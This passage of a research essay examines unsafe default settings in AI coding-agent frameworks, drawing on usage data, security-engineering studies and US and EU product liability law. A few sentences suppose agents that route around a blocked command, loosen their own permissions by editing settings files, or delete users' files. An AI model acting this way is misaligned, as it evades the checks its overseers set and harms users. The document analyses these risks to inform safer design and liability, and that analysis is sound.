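The 62% figure combines two very different acts. Clicking "don't ask again" for a test command removes little protection, while using bypass mode removes nearly every check. The 25% figure is a clearer measure of bypass mode, but it counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for many of them. Anthropic does not report how many of these sessions ran inside a container or another isolated environment, where it recommends using the mode. The figures therefore measure loosened settings rather than unsafe ones, and the number of sessions in which an agent could have done serious damage is unknown.

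Anthropic published the June data to explain why it was replacing prompts with a classifier, so it had a reason to stress how poorly prompts work. Its strongest evidence is that users approved 97% of permission requests, though a careful user would also approve most of them because most are probably harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse the agent when the question seemed worth their attention. This suggests that the stream of small requests was part of the problem. One customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

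For the second premise, these numbers matter most as evidence of what the supplier knew. A claimant normally has to argue that a supplier should have anticipated how people would use its product, but Anthropic had measured this use and had seen the share of users with allow rules grow by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also acted on this knowledge by making auto mode ignore allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, although these rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Suppliers that collect no usage data could plead ignorance more plausibly than Anthropic, but its published figures will make this harder for other makers of coding agents.

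### Few project files set limits

For *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) searched 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found 6,145 configuration files for AI coding agents. Only 31 of these files (0.5%) declared any limit on the agent's permissions, compared with 33% of the files that configure GitHub's own automation system.

These files can contain few permission rules even if half of Claude Code's users have written some, because Madatha and Anthropic counted different things. Madatha looked for declared limits, such as a list of the only tools an agent may use, while Anthropic counted rules that let more commands through. Madatha also counted files in public repositories, while Anthropic counted users, many of whom work on private code or keep settings on their own computers. Bypass mode may leave no trace in a project because a user can turn it on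 by typing a flag.

Another reason is that many of the files contain written instructions to the model, such as which coding style to follow, and don't need to mention permissions. Madatha's software for finding permission declarations was also unreliable. He rejected six of its 37 matches as false, and he warns that a few more errors either way would noticeably change the result. The survey is good evidence that shared limits are rare, but not that the true figure is 0.5%.

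It also does not show that the agents in these projects ran without limits, since their users may have relied on the tool's defaults or on company-wide settings. Garner Health, for example, used centrally managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and those settings would not appear in a project file.

Madatha also found that 58% of the agent files had never changed after their author first saved them. Half the files were no more than about four months old, so some had had little time to change. Still, people seem to revisit these files less often than other configuration files, because automation files in the survey changed more often per month, even when he compared only files created since the start of 2024.

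When a project sets no limits of its own, a developer who joins it gets the supplier's default settings, plus any rules already saved on their own machine. By default, OpenCode lets the agent do most things in the project without asking. Codex runs the agent in a sandbox unless the developer has turned the sandbox off.

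## What security engineering has found about safe defaults

Security engineers have held for decades that design matters more than users' care, and some have tested this by comparing designs or by counting exposed systems before and after a default changed. The case for calling easy misconfigurability a defect depends on this view, because a supplier can answer most complaints about an unsafe configuration by saying that a careful user would have avoided it.

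### The principle and its reason

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, set out eight design principles. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* state one of them, fail-safe defaults, as "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". A system that follows this principle starts with no access and lists what to allow, instead of starting with everything open and listing what to forbid. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares the principle to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in.

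The principle exists because designers make mistakes. If they leave an entry off a list of permissions, the system refuses someone who should have had access, and that person complains. But a missing prohibition lets the system allow something it should have refused, and nobody notices in normal use. One example is a Claude Code deny rule that blocks `git push` but misses `git -C . push`.

Another of the eight principles, psychological acceptability, is in tension with safe defaults because it requires protection to be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine. Saltzer and Schroeder also used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which allows for human judgment and so discourages abuse. An approval prompt is a prescript. They drew their principles from experience and did not test them, so their paper does not show how often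 people would override a safe default that got in their way.

### Same mistakes, different programs

Researchers can separate poor design from user carelessness by making similar configuration mistakes in several programs and comparing the results. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, did this with seven server systems, including the Apache web server, the MySQL database and a commercial storage product. Their tool read the programs' source code and inferred about 3,800 constraints on their settings, such as a permitted range of values. It then broke these constraints, ran each program's own tests and checked whether any message identified the faulty setting.

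The tool found 743 bad reactions, of which only 26 were crashes or hangs. In 599 cases, about four in five, the program kept running and silently changed or ignored the user's setting. Squid, a web proxy, treated many on/off settings as off unless the value was the word "on", so an administrator who wrote "yes" or "enable" got the opposite of what they wanted. Squid's developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

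Some programs handled the injected errors much better than others. PostgreSQL, a database with 231 settings, had 49 bad reactions, while the file-transfer server VSFTP had 126 with only 124 settings. The comparison is rough because the tool did not inject the same number of errors into each program. But Xu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to PostgreSQL's design, which requires developers to declare the type and limits of every setting in one central structure. This makes it easy to check all values the same way.

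The researchers also looked at problems that users had reported with four of the systems. Judging in hindsight, they estimated that better design could have avoided 24% to 38% of the problems, depending on the system, which leaves most of them unsolved. In some of the remaining cases (4% to 25%), the program had already printed a message naming the faulty setting, but the user still needed help.

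A larger group of the remaining cases, 18% to 38%, involved valid settings that did not do what the user intended. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (2011), an earlier study from the same research group, found that only 38.1% to 53.7% of mistaken settings clearly broke a rule. This limits what the research can show about agent frameworks, where unsafe settings are usually valid. The address 0.0.0.0 is valid and bypass mode is a documented option, so a program that checked every value would accept both.

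The developers confirmed or fixed 364 of the 743 problems, but some blamed the users. One wrote that people who do not work carefully "should not maintain the server at all". Others answered that the manual explained the setting, though MySQL's manual, for example, had 4,502 pages.

### An experiment on developers

The best evidence on security comes from *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), an experiment in which Acar, Backes and colleagues recruited Python developers through GitHub and randomly assigned each to one of five encryption libraries. Three libraries (cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl) were designed to be easy to use, while PyCrypto and M2Crypto left more of the technical choices to the developer. Participants knew that security mattered because they were writing short programs for an imaginary app whose users collected sensitive information in dangerous places.

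The researchers then checked which of the working programs were secure. For tasks using symmetric encryption, where the same key locks and unlocks the data, the odds of a secure program were about 19 times as high with cryptography.io as with PyCrypto, 25 times as high with Keyczar, and 11 times as high with PyNaCl. (Odds are the chance of a secure program divided by the chance of an insecure one, so this does not mean "19 times as likely".) A developer's security background multiplied the odds by only 1.6, and the margin of error included no effect. Experience with Python made no noticeable difference.

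So the library mattered far more than the developer's expertise. The experiment did not measure how careful the developers were, but in about 20% of the working solutions, the developer believed that insecure code was secure. Extra care is unlikely to help a developer who sees nothing wrong with the code.

The main weakness is that many people dropped out. Of the 1,571 who agreed to take part, only 256 counted in the main results. The odds of finishing with Keyczar or M2Crypto were about half those with PyCrypto. The people who persisted with Keyczar may have been unusually able, which would exaggerate its advantage. Only 23 Keyczar solutions worked, and 18 of those were secure. Outside an experiment, a developer who cannot get Keyczar to work will probably try another library, perhaps PyCrypto, which participants found much easier to use.

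A safe design also protects people only while they stay within it. Cryptography.io has a simple layer called "recipes" and a low-level one called "hazmat" (hazardous materials). Recipes covered most of the symmetric tasks in the study, but the asymmetric tasks, which use a pair of keys, mostly required hazmat. For those tasks, the researchers' model implies that the library's advantage over PyCrypto shrinks from 19 times the odds of secure code to about 1.5 times. The asymmetric tasks were also harder to get working, so the low-level layer may not be the whole cause. Still, the alarming name did not keep participants' code secure when they had to use that layer.

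Examples also mattered. Eleven participants using PyCrypto chose DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them mentioned blog or forum posts that contained insecure code. PraisonAI's sample file posed the same problem more directly because the supplier itself provided the unsafe example.

### MongoDB changes its default twice

Experiments last an hour or two, but a default can affect users for years. The history of the database MongoDB provides a longer test because its supplier tightened an unsafe default in two stages. According to Security Affairs' *MongoDB admins exposed 600 terabytes of data by using un-patched versions*, versions up to 2.4.14 accepted connections from any machine by default, a problem a user had raised in 2012. They also required no login unless the owner turned one on.

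According to MongoDB's release notes, version 2.6 accepted only local connections by default if the user installed it from the official packages for the main Linux families. Version 3.6, released in late 2017, extended this default to every copy.

| Date | Default at the time | What scans found |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Local only in official Linux packages | About 30,000 open databases |
| December 2015 | Same | At least 35,000 open databases |
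| January 2017 | Same | About 56,000 servers, roughly half held to ransom |
| January 2026 | Local only in every copy since version 3.6 | Over 200,000 servers, about 3,100 of them open |

MongoDB's first change to a safer default looks like a failure. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*, based on the company's internet-wide scans, reported that the number of open MongoDB databases rose by more than 5,000 between July and December 2015. The most common version among them was 3.0.7, which came out after the change. *Number of leaking MongoDB databases increasing* (2015) quotes Shodan's founder, John Matherly, suggesting that people were changing the safer default or keeping their old settings when they upgraded.

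The release notes suggest a third explanation, which is that some of these owners may never have overridden a safe default, because version 3.0 was still open by default when installed without the official packages. Old versions also remained common. Among the five versions Shodan found most often, 7,038 databases ran some form of 2.4 and 4,266 ran 3.0. Shodan's earlier post, *It's the Data, Stupid!*, suggested that cloud providers' ready-made server images might be spreading outdated copies.

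MongoDB's official packages were also easy to open to the network by accident. Users could make the database listen on all interfaces by typing a single `#` in front of the configuration line that set the network address, as instructed in a comment in the file. According to MongoDB's issue tracker, this stopped working in version 3.6, because a database with no address set now accepted only local connections. The new behavior is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, since a missing entry results in less access.

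The ransom attacks came between the two changes. Attackers found open databases, deleted the contents and left notes demanding payment. SecurityWeek reported that over 33,000 databases were hijacked in early 2017. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) found about 56,000 MongoDB servers that January, roughly half of them held to ransom. In a second wave that September, one group claimed over 22,000 attacks, according to SecurityWeek. The same month, MongoDB announced that it would extend the local-only default.

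By January 2026, the number of open MongoDB servers had fallen about 91% from Shodan's count in December 2015, even though there are probably more MongoDB servers overall now. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, used Shodan's data to find over 200,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, of which about 3,100 had no access restrictions. Attackers had already wiped 1,416 of the 3,100.

The second change probably contributed to this fall, but the two counts cannot show how much. The ransom attacks destroyed many open databases and gave other owners a strong reason to close theirs. More companies now pay a provider to run their databases, and cloud firewalls have improved. The counts may also define "open" differently, and they are more than ten years apart, so they cannot show when the decline began. Yearly counts, broken down by version and installation method, would be much better evidence.

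A safer design was already available. In 2015, Shodan noted that MySQL, PostgreSQL and most similar databases listened only locally and required some form of authorisation by default. Written warnings had not been enough. The Register (2015) reported that the security firm BinaryEdge had run a scan and found companies exposing Redis, another database, although its developers clearly said not to connect it directly to the internet.

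### Factory passwords and the Mirai botnet

Mirai was malicious software that took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers in 2016. Its operators used them to flood websites and internet services with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) explains that an infected device contacted random addresses and tried ten logins from a list of 62, many of them factory passwords. Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours.

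The victims of the traffic floods had no control over the cameras' passwords. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the mix of infected devices depended strongly on the market share and design decisions of a few manufacturers. This supports the view that design determines how often devices are unsafe, since a manufacturer that ships every camera with the same password leaves all its customers vulnerable until they change it. However, they could identify a device's type or maker in only 31.5% of their scan records, and they did not compare infection rates with those of similar devices that had unique passwords.

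Mirai is even less informative about what happens when a default improves. The number of infected devices peaked at 600,000 in November 2016, after a new variant began exploiting a bug in routers, so passwords alone did not cause the peak. The number then fell to about 100,000 by February 2017, too soon for redesigned cameras to have replaced the old ones. Network operators may have contributed to the drop by stepping in. Infections fell by 98.5% on Telefónica Colombia's network, which had hosted the most.

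### Cloud storage and Office macros

In April 2023, Amazon began blocking public access by default on every new "bucket", a storage container in its S3 service. Buckets were already private by default, so the change mainly added a second switch that an owner has to turn off before publishing anything. That should prevent some accidents, but the effect is hard to measure because existing buckets kept their settings. A fall in the total number of public buckets would partly depend on how quickly owners deleted old ones. A fair comparison would look only at newly created buckets, before and after the change.

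Microsoft's change concerned macros, small programs inside Office documents that attackers had long used to infect computers. Until 2022, a user who opened a document from the internet could run its macros by clicking a button in a warning bar. Microsoft then removed that button for such files, so running the macros took several deliberate steps. It paused the rollout that July after customers complained and resumed it a few weeks later.

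Attackers responded by moving some of the same attacks to other kinds of files, such as shortcuts and disk images, so a count of malicious macros would overstate how effective the new default was. The relevant number is how many computers attackers infected by any route, which also depends on how many attacks they attempted and how good other defences were.

### How safe defaults come undone

Saltzer and Schroeder favored systems that deny access by default, partly because people notice when such a system wrongly refuses them. But the person who notices is usually trying to get something done, and the easiest fix may be to open everything. If a database accepts only local connections, an application can't reach it after the owner moves the application to another computer. If the owner changes the database's listening address to 0.0.0.0, the application works again and nothing on the screen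 suggests a problem.

Containers make this more likely because a program that listens only inside its container is unreachable from outside. Morag searched a public library of container images and over three months found 763 that started MongoDB with the open address. Most had a few hundred downloads, but two widely used projects had more than 15,000 each. The database is exposed to the internet only if someone also connects the container's port to the outside network. The image's author and the person who runs it can therefore each take a reasonable step and together create an open database.

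Designers also choose what happens when a user changes a safe default. MongoDB 3.6 accepted only local connections by default, but its release notes merely advised owners to consider turning on a login before opening it to other machines. An owner who opened it and ignored the advice lost the only protection. *NoSQL Breakdown* (2020) found that most database services of the same general kind offered access controls but let anyone in by default. OpenClaw's current gateway handles this better because it does not open to other machines without a login, so one change no longer removes both protections.

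In November 2017, TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* predicted that accidental exposure "won't be an issue any more". More than eight years later, Morag put several unprotected MongoDB databases online as decoys, and attackers left ransom notes in all of them within days. He works for Flare, which sells a service for finding such exposures, but anyone with access to Shodan can check his count of open servers. The problem is much smaller than in 2017, but the owners of servers that are still open remain easy targets.

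### Which findings carry over to agents

The findings about network settings apply almost unchanged to agent frameworks. OpenClaw's gateway and a MongoDB server both listen for connections and are safer when they listen only locally, and owners open them to outside connections for similar reasons. OpenClaw's developers could have learned from MongoDB's history that a local-only default would not be enough without a login.

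Approval prompts are harder to compare. The owner of a database deals with the closed network once, during installation, but someone using a coding agent may see prompts all day. The pressure to override the default is therefore much greater, and a stricter default can lead to more harm. Suppose that Agent A asks before every command, and 30% of its users get tired of this and switch to bypass mode. Agent B runs commands without asking inside a sandbox, and only 5% of its users turn the sandbox off. If the expected harm per day is 0.5 units with prompts, 1 unit in the sandbox and 10 units with no protection, the averages are:

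- Agent A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.35
- Agent B: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

The numbers are invented, but they show why a supplier needs to know how many people will abandon a default as well as how safe it is for those who keep it. Keyczar had a similar problem, since its users had trouble writing working code, although the code that did work was secure.

The biggest difference is that an agent with loose settings can do harm without an attacker. An open database does no harm until a stranger finds it, which may give the owner a few days to notice. An agent in bypass mode can delete the wrong folder in its first minute while trying to do what its user asked. Keeping the agent off the public internet therefore does not remove the risk. Internet scans also cannot detect this exposure, because an agent with full access to a laptop looks the same from outside as one in a sandbox.

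The objection that attackers will work around safe defaults is weaker for agents. Criminals who can no longer use macros look for another way in, but an agent that makes an honest mistake is not trying to do damage. A sandbox that prevents accidental deletions should therefore keep working. The exception is an agent that responds to a blocked command by trying another way to finish its task. This is one reason to prefer limits enforced by the operating system over rules that match the text of commands.

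Agents may also misconfigure software on their users' behalf. A developer who once copied a database setting from a forum may now ask a coding agent to write it. If the agent adds a line that opens network access to make the application work, the developer may never see that line. An agent that can edit its own settings file could loosen its own permissions in the same way. The 2017 experiment cannot show whether current models choose better than its human participants did, but it suggests that suppliers should test the configurations their agents write as well as those their users choose.

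For agents, the closest equivalent to that experiment is Yan's comparison of written rules with case-by-case approval, but it did not measure how often people set up an agent unsafely. Anthropic is better placed to study that. It could start by comparing accidents before and after it made auto mode the default, although the users it switched may differ from those who had picked their own setting, and the models kept changing. A better test would randomly assign new users to different defaults and record how many still had a sandbox, a working login and narrow permissions a month later.

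## Whether an agent framework is a product, and which losses the law covers

Evidence about safe defaults helps a claimant under product liability law only if the framework is legally a product. The argument's first premise is that it is, and that a supplier is responsible for it. The claimant must also have suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates. This requirement may matter more in practice, because agents that cause harm usually destroy files or misspend money and rarely injure anyone.

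### Why American courts hesitated

American judges developed strict liability for physical goods. The Second Restatement's examples include a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third Restatement defines a product as commercially distributed tangible personal property, but other things can count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Software could therefore qualify, though a claimant has to persuade the court.

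One reason for caution was the distinction between products and services. According to Sharkey, this distinction began as a reaction to strict liability. Doctors, architects and accountants sell their judgment, and courts did not want to hold them liable for a bad outcome unless they had been careless. But courts never settled on a consistent definition of a service. Software can look like a service, especially when the supplier runs it on its own computers and keeps changing it.

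Courts were also reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable for the book's contents. But the court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had called products because pilots use them much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too.

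### Design features and ideas

In recent decisions, courts often look at the feature the claimant blames instead of classifying the whole app. A federal judge in California did this in 2023 and allowed product claims about some design features of social media platforms. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app was a product. However, a California state judge ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them continue. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes the law as unsettled for both AI models and other software on whether they are products.

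*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) extended the feature-by-feature approach to generative AI. A mother sued after her teenage son became attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app and killed himself. The company argued that its app was a service and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, as opposed to ideas or expressions within it. The mother complained about what the chatbots had said, but also that the app did not check users' ages and gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. The judge reasoned that these alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

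The judge limited the ruling to claims about the app's design, although Ramakrishnan summarises it as a holding that such chatbots are products. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed that the mother's allegations were true and did not find the app defective. On free speech, she said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls her analysis of this issue cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling.

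Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) warned that early wins like this might give claimants false hope or prompt enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry. So far, courts seem to be moving in the claimants' direction. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, cites *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending their focus on design from social media to AI. VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in October that chatbots were being treated as products instead of speech, but listed damage by agents as a question still to come.

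An agent framework should be easier to classify as a product than a chatbot. Strangers can get into a server if its login check is off, and a flag can remove the sandbox, regardless of what the model writes. If a user types in a destructive command that the model recommended, the complaint is mainly about the advice, but if the framework runs that command without asking, the complaint is about how the framework handles commands.

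PraisonAI's sample configuration file is harder to classify. It works more like a part of the machine, because the program reads it and does what it specifies, but the supplier could compare it to the mushroom encyclopedia, since it is text that a person chose to follow. A blog post recommending the same settings would be closer to the encyclopedia.

A supplier might also argue that source code is speech. American appeals courts have accepted that it can be, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) one of them upheld restrictions on a program because of what it did. A claim about an open login check likewise concerns what the code does.

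### What the European directive covers

European law will soon avoid most of this argument. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, No. 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear what counted as a "product". The new directive expressly covers software, whether it runs on the user's device or as a cloud service.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design it, or markets it under their own name. Anthropic is therefore the manufacturer of Claude Code, and a bank that put its own brand on another company's agent would be one too. If the manufacturer is outside the European Union, as many suppliers of agent frameworks are, the injured person can also claim against an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

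The language model can count as part of the product. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer is responsible for components within its control. Anthropic supplies both Claude Code and the model behind it, so it would probably be responsible for both. Other frameworks let users connect a model of their choice. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or recommending a brand.

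The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's summary. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

This cut-off is harder to apply to an agent framework, which may change every week, than to a product that stays the same after sale. "Placing on the market" means the first time a product is supplied in the EU, so a supplier could argue that a tool released in 2025 is still an old product. But under the recitals, substantially modified software counts as newly supplied when the modification is made. A routine bug fix would not be a substantial modification, but replacing approval prompts with a classifier might be, if it increased the risk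 in a way the supplier had not foreseen in its original risk assessment. The first cases about existing tools may therefore depend on their version histories.

National law still matters because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. If a member state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant might still have to argue that software is a product. States that have written the directive into their law cannot make its rules stricter or more lenient, except where the directive allows it.

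### Free software and the companies that build on it

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in a public repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially, and the recitals presume that non-profit organisations are usually outside the rules too. The main aim of the exclusion is to avoid discouraging research and innovation.

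But software can be free and still be commercial. The directive applies if the supplier charges money for the software, or receives personal data in exchange and uses it for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It also covers products given away in the course of business. OpenAI, for example, publishes the source code of Codex CLI but sells access to the models the tool uses, so it would struggle to present Codex as a non-commercial project.

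American law may reach a similar result. Ramakrishnan notes that the Third Restatement covers businesses that give away products to promote other commercial activity. He therefore thinks product liability arguably applies to a company that releases an open-source model for commercial advantage, but almost certainly not to one that releases it without such a motive. The same reasoning would apply to a free framework released to sell model access.

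If PraisonAI's developers supply it without any commercial activity, the directive gives a victim no claim against them, however bad the default. If they sell a hosted version or paid support, a court would have to decide whether that makes the free version commercial, because the directive has no specific rule on this. The recitals also exclude the "mere source code of software" from the directive because it counts as information. That probably does not exempt every program distributed as source code, since people download such programs to run them, but a supplier could argue that it does.

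A company that builds free software into a commercial product is responsible for that software. Suppose a travel agency sells a booking assistant based on a volunteer-made agent library, and a defect in the library makes the assistant delete customers' personal files. The customers can claim against the agency but not the volunteers. This gives the agency a reason to check the library's defaults, which it can do more easily than its customers.

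If the library comes from a commercial supplier, customers can claim against both that supplier and the company that made the finished product. The supplier has a defence if the defect is due to the finished product's design or to that company's instructions. This defence will often help library suppliers, because libraries leave most safety choices to the developer. It would help less if the supplier's own component left its login check open by default.

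### Four losses

According to Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Australian consumer law has defined software as goods since 2010. That does not mean the law covers every loss software causes. Its product liability rules cover damage to other goods only if those goods are of a kind people typically acquire for personal or household use. Nguyen wants the rules to cover more kinds of damage.

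In the United States, the Third Restatement limits product liability to harm to persons or property. The economic-loss rule excludes purely financial losses and damage to the defective product itself. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about faulty ship turbines, the Supreme Court reasoned that when a product damages only itself, the buyer has lost the benefit of a bargain, which contract law already covers. But if the product damages the claimant's other property, the claimant can usually recover the resulting financial losses as well.

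Whether product liability law covers the losses an agent causes depends largely on whether data counts as property. Courts in insurance cases have disagreed on this. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a company had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped programming information from its computers. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. These courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles what a claimant can recover in a product liability case.

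The table applies both systems to four losses. It assumes that the framework is a product and that a design defect caused the harm.

| Loss | American product liability | European directive |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer's deleted photographs | Possibly, if data counts as property | Yes, if the photographs were private and there was no free way to restore them |
| A company's deleted database | Possibly, but a business customer may be limited to contract law | No |
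| A mistaken payment | Usually no | No |
| A stranger's physical injury | Yes | Yes |

The directive covers the destruction of data, including deleted photographs, and the cost of recovering it. If the owner has a backup, there may be no loss to compensate. Compensation for distress at losing irreplaceable pictures depends on national law. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately, whereas it excludes physical property only when it is used exclusively for work. If a freelancer uses one laptop and one photo library for both work and family, the directive could therefore cover damage to the laptop but not the loss of the photographs. An American claimant might win and still receive little, since family photographs have almost no market value.

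If an agent deletes a company's database, the company cannot claim under the directive, which covers only natural persons' losses. It would have to rely on contract or on national rules about fault. American law has no such limit, but some states restrict claims by business customers. In *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), Michigan's highest court limited dairy farmers to remedies under sales law even though they blamed a faulty milking system for harming their cattle. A supplier could raise the same objection against a company that installed the agent itself. The objection is weaker if the agent was working for somebody else, because the database's owner never had a contract with the supplier in which it could have negotiated over the risk.

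If an agent pays the wrong person, the loss is purely financial. The directive leaves such losses to other areas of law, and the economic-loss rule normally bars a product liability claim in the United States. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an agent would bear any resulting losses. Such a customer would need a claim under banking law, a contract or some other rule.

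If an agent connected to a smart home closes a garage door on a visitor, both legal systems cover this kind of harm, even if the visitor never bought or used the agent.

Data leaks are a fifth possibility, and are likely when strangers can reach an agent's gateway. The directive distinguishes them from the destruction of data and leaves leaks to data protection law, so a person whose passwords leaked through an exposed gateway could not claim under the directive for the leak alone.

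These limits exclude many of the accidents that make agent settings a concern. When a coding agent in bypass mode deletes a developer's work, the directive does not cover the loss because the data is professional. The directive may still affect how suppliers behave, since the same defect could harm consumers.

### The preference for negligence

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main basis for liability, although he is open to some strict liability for AI products. One of his reasons is that product liability requires a sale or other commercial distribution. A company that builds an agent only for its own staff has distributed nothing, so product liability would not apply if the agent damaged an outsider's server. Negligence could still apply, as it could to a developer who carelessly gives software away.

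He also thinks that asking juries about design can distract them from the real problem. A model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) come from training, not directly from a developer's design, so the real complaint may be that the developer tested the model too little. This concern applies less to most permission settings, because people write them by hand. PraisonAI's developers, for example, could have made their login check safer by changing a default value and requiring a token. The concern applies more to a classifier that decides which commands to allow, where a claimant might object to the supplier's testing as much as to the design.

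Product liability law still tends to focus on consumers, even though bystanders can sue. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which people injured by a bomb made from fertiliser lost their claim because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. A court taking a similar approach to agents could ask whether a developer expected bypass mode to be dangerous, even if someone else was harmed.

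Scholars disagree about how liability would affect safety research. Sharkey thinks it forces suppliers to investigate their products and produces information that regulators need. Ramakrishnan thinks that it can discourage testing and disclosure because the results may become evidence in court, and that strict liability would make this worse. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to push for less candour. A supplier that took such advice might not publish figures like Anthropic's on bypass mode, or might never collect them.

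American product liability can apply to everyone who distributes a defective product, not just its maker, so it could reach volunteers. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who builds a free public app around a model that someone else released without a commercial motive. If courts extended product liability to that release, they might have to extend it to the app too, even though the hobbyist had little ability to find the model's defects. The European exclusion protects both developers but may leave a victim with nobody to claim against under the directive.

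Negligence would let a court ask whether the volunteers took reasonable care, given what they knew. But it would not automatically cover the financial losses that agents often cause, because the economic-loss rule also restricts negligence claims. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow recovery for economic injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That might help the victim of an agent that commits fraud, but it would be less useful after a mistake such as a payment to the wrong account.

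### Proposals to change the law

Several American proposals would settle at least part of the product question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties also want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. They pushed for this in September 2026, partly in response to cyberattacks by rogue agents.

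The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026, is a model bill with no legal force unless a state enacts it. It would classify the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would consider whether a model supported suitable controls, including approval of each action when a person directs the model interactively. A control that people cannot realistically use would not by itself defeat a claim, which would help claimants who blame frequent, tiresome approval prompts.

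However, the bill covers models, and its definition excludes conventional software that only follows predetermined rules. Much of a framework's permission system is such software. If the same company supplies the model and the framework, a court could consider the framework's approval prompts when judging the model. An independent framework supplier could share liability for integrating a defective model, but the bill would not clearly cover a framework that used a sound model and left its own login check off.

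In Europe, the dispute is about rules that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. They would have complemented the new product liability directive by making fault-based claims easier to prove. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability legislation in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the AI Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. For a company whose database an agent deleted, the withdrawn proposal would have been more useful than the product liability directive, because it covered claims by companies and any type of damage that national law recognised.

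## What safety users are entitled to expect

Even if a framework counts as a product and the law covers the loss, the claimant must still prove that the design was defective. The older American test compares the product with what an ordinary user would expect. The European test sounds similar, but its standard is the safety people are entitled to expect, which may be more than experience has led them to expect.

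### From comment i to *Barker*

The consumer-expectation test comes from comment i, one of the official notes to section 402A. Under the comment, a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given "the ordinary knowledge common to the community". The drafters wanted to protect sellers of sugar, butter and liquor, which everyone knows can harm health. The test therefore began as a way to limit the liability of sellers whose products were obviously dangerous.

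In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California made consumers' expectations a minimum standard for product safety. A man with little training was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift. He jumped clear when the load seemed to tip on sloping ground, and falling lumber hit him. The trial judge had told the jury to decide whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use. The Supreme Court rejected that instruction and held that a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, whether the person was using it as intended or in some other reasonably foreseeable way. A product that meets this standard can still fail the risk-utility test.

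The words "reasonably foreseeable" help claimants in cases about agent settings. A supplier may intend bypass mode only for isolated containers, but under *Barker* it must also consider where else people will predictably use it. A claimant can often rely on circumstantial evidence even if the accident makes it impossible to identify the exact fault, which would help if an agent had deleted its own logs.

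### The limit in *Soule*

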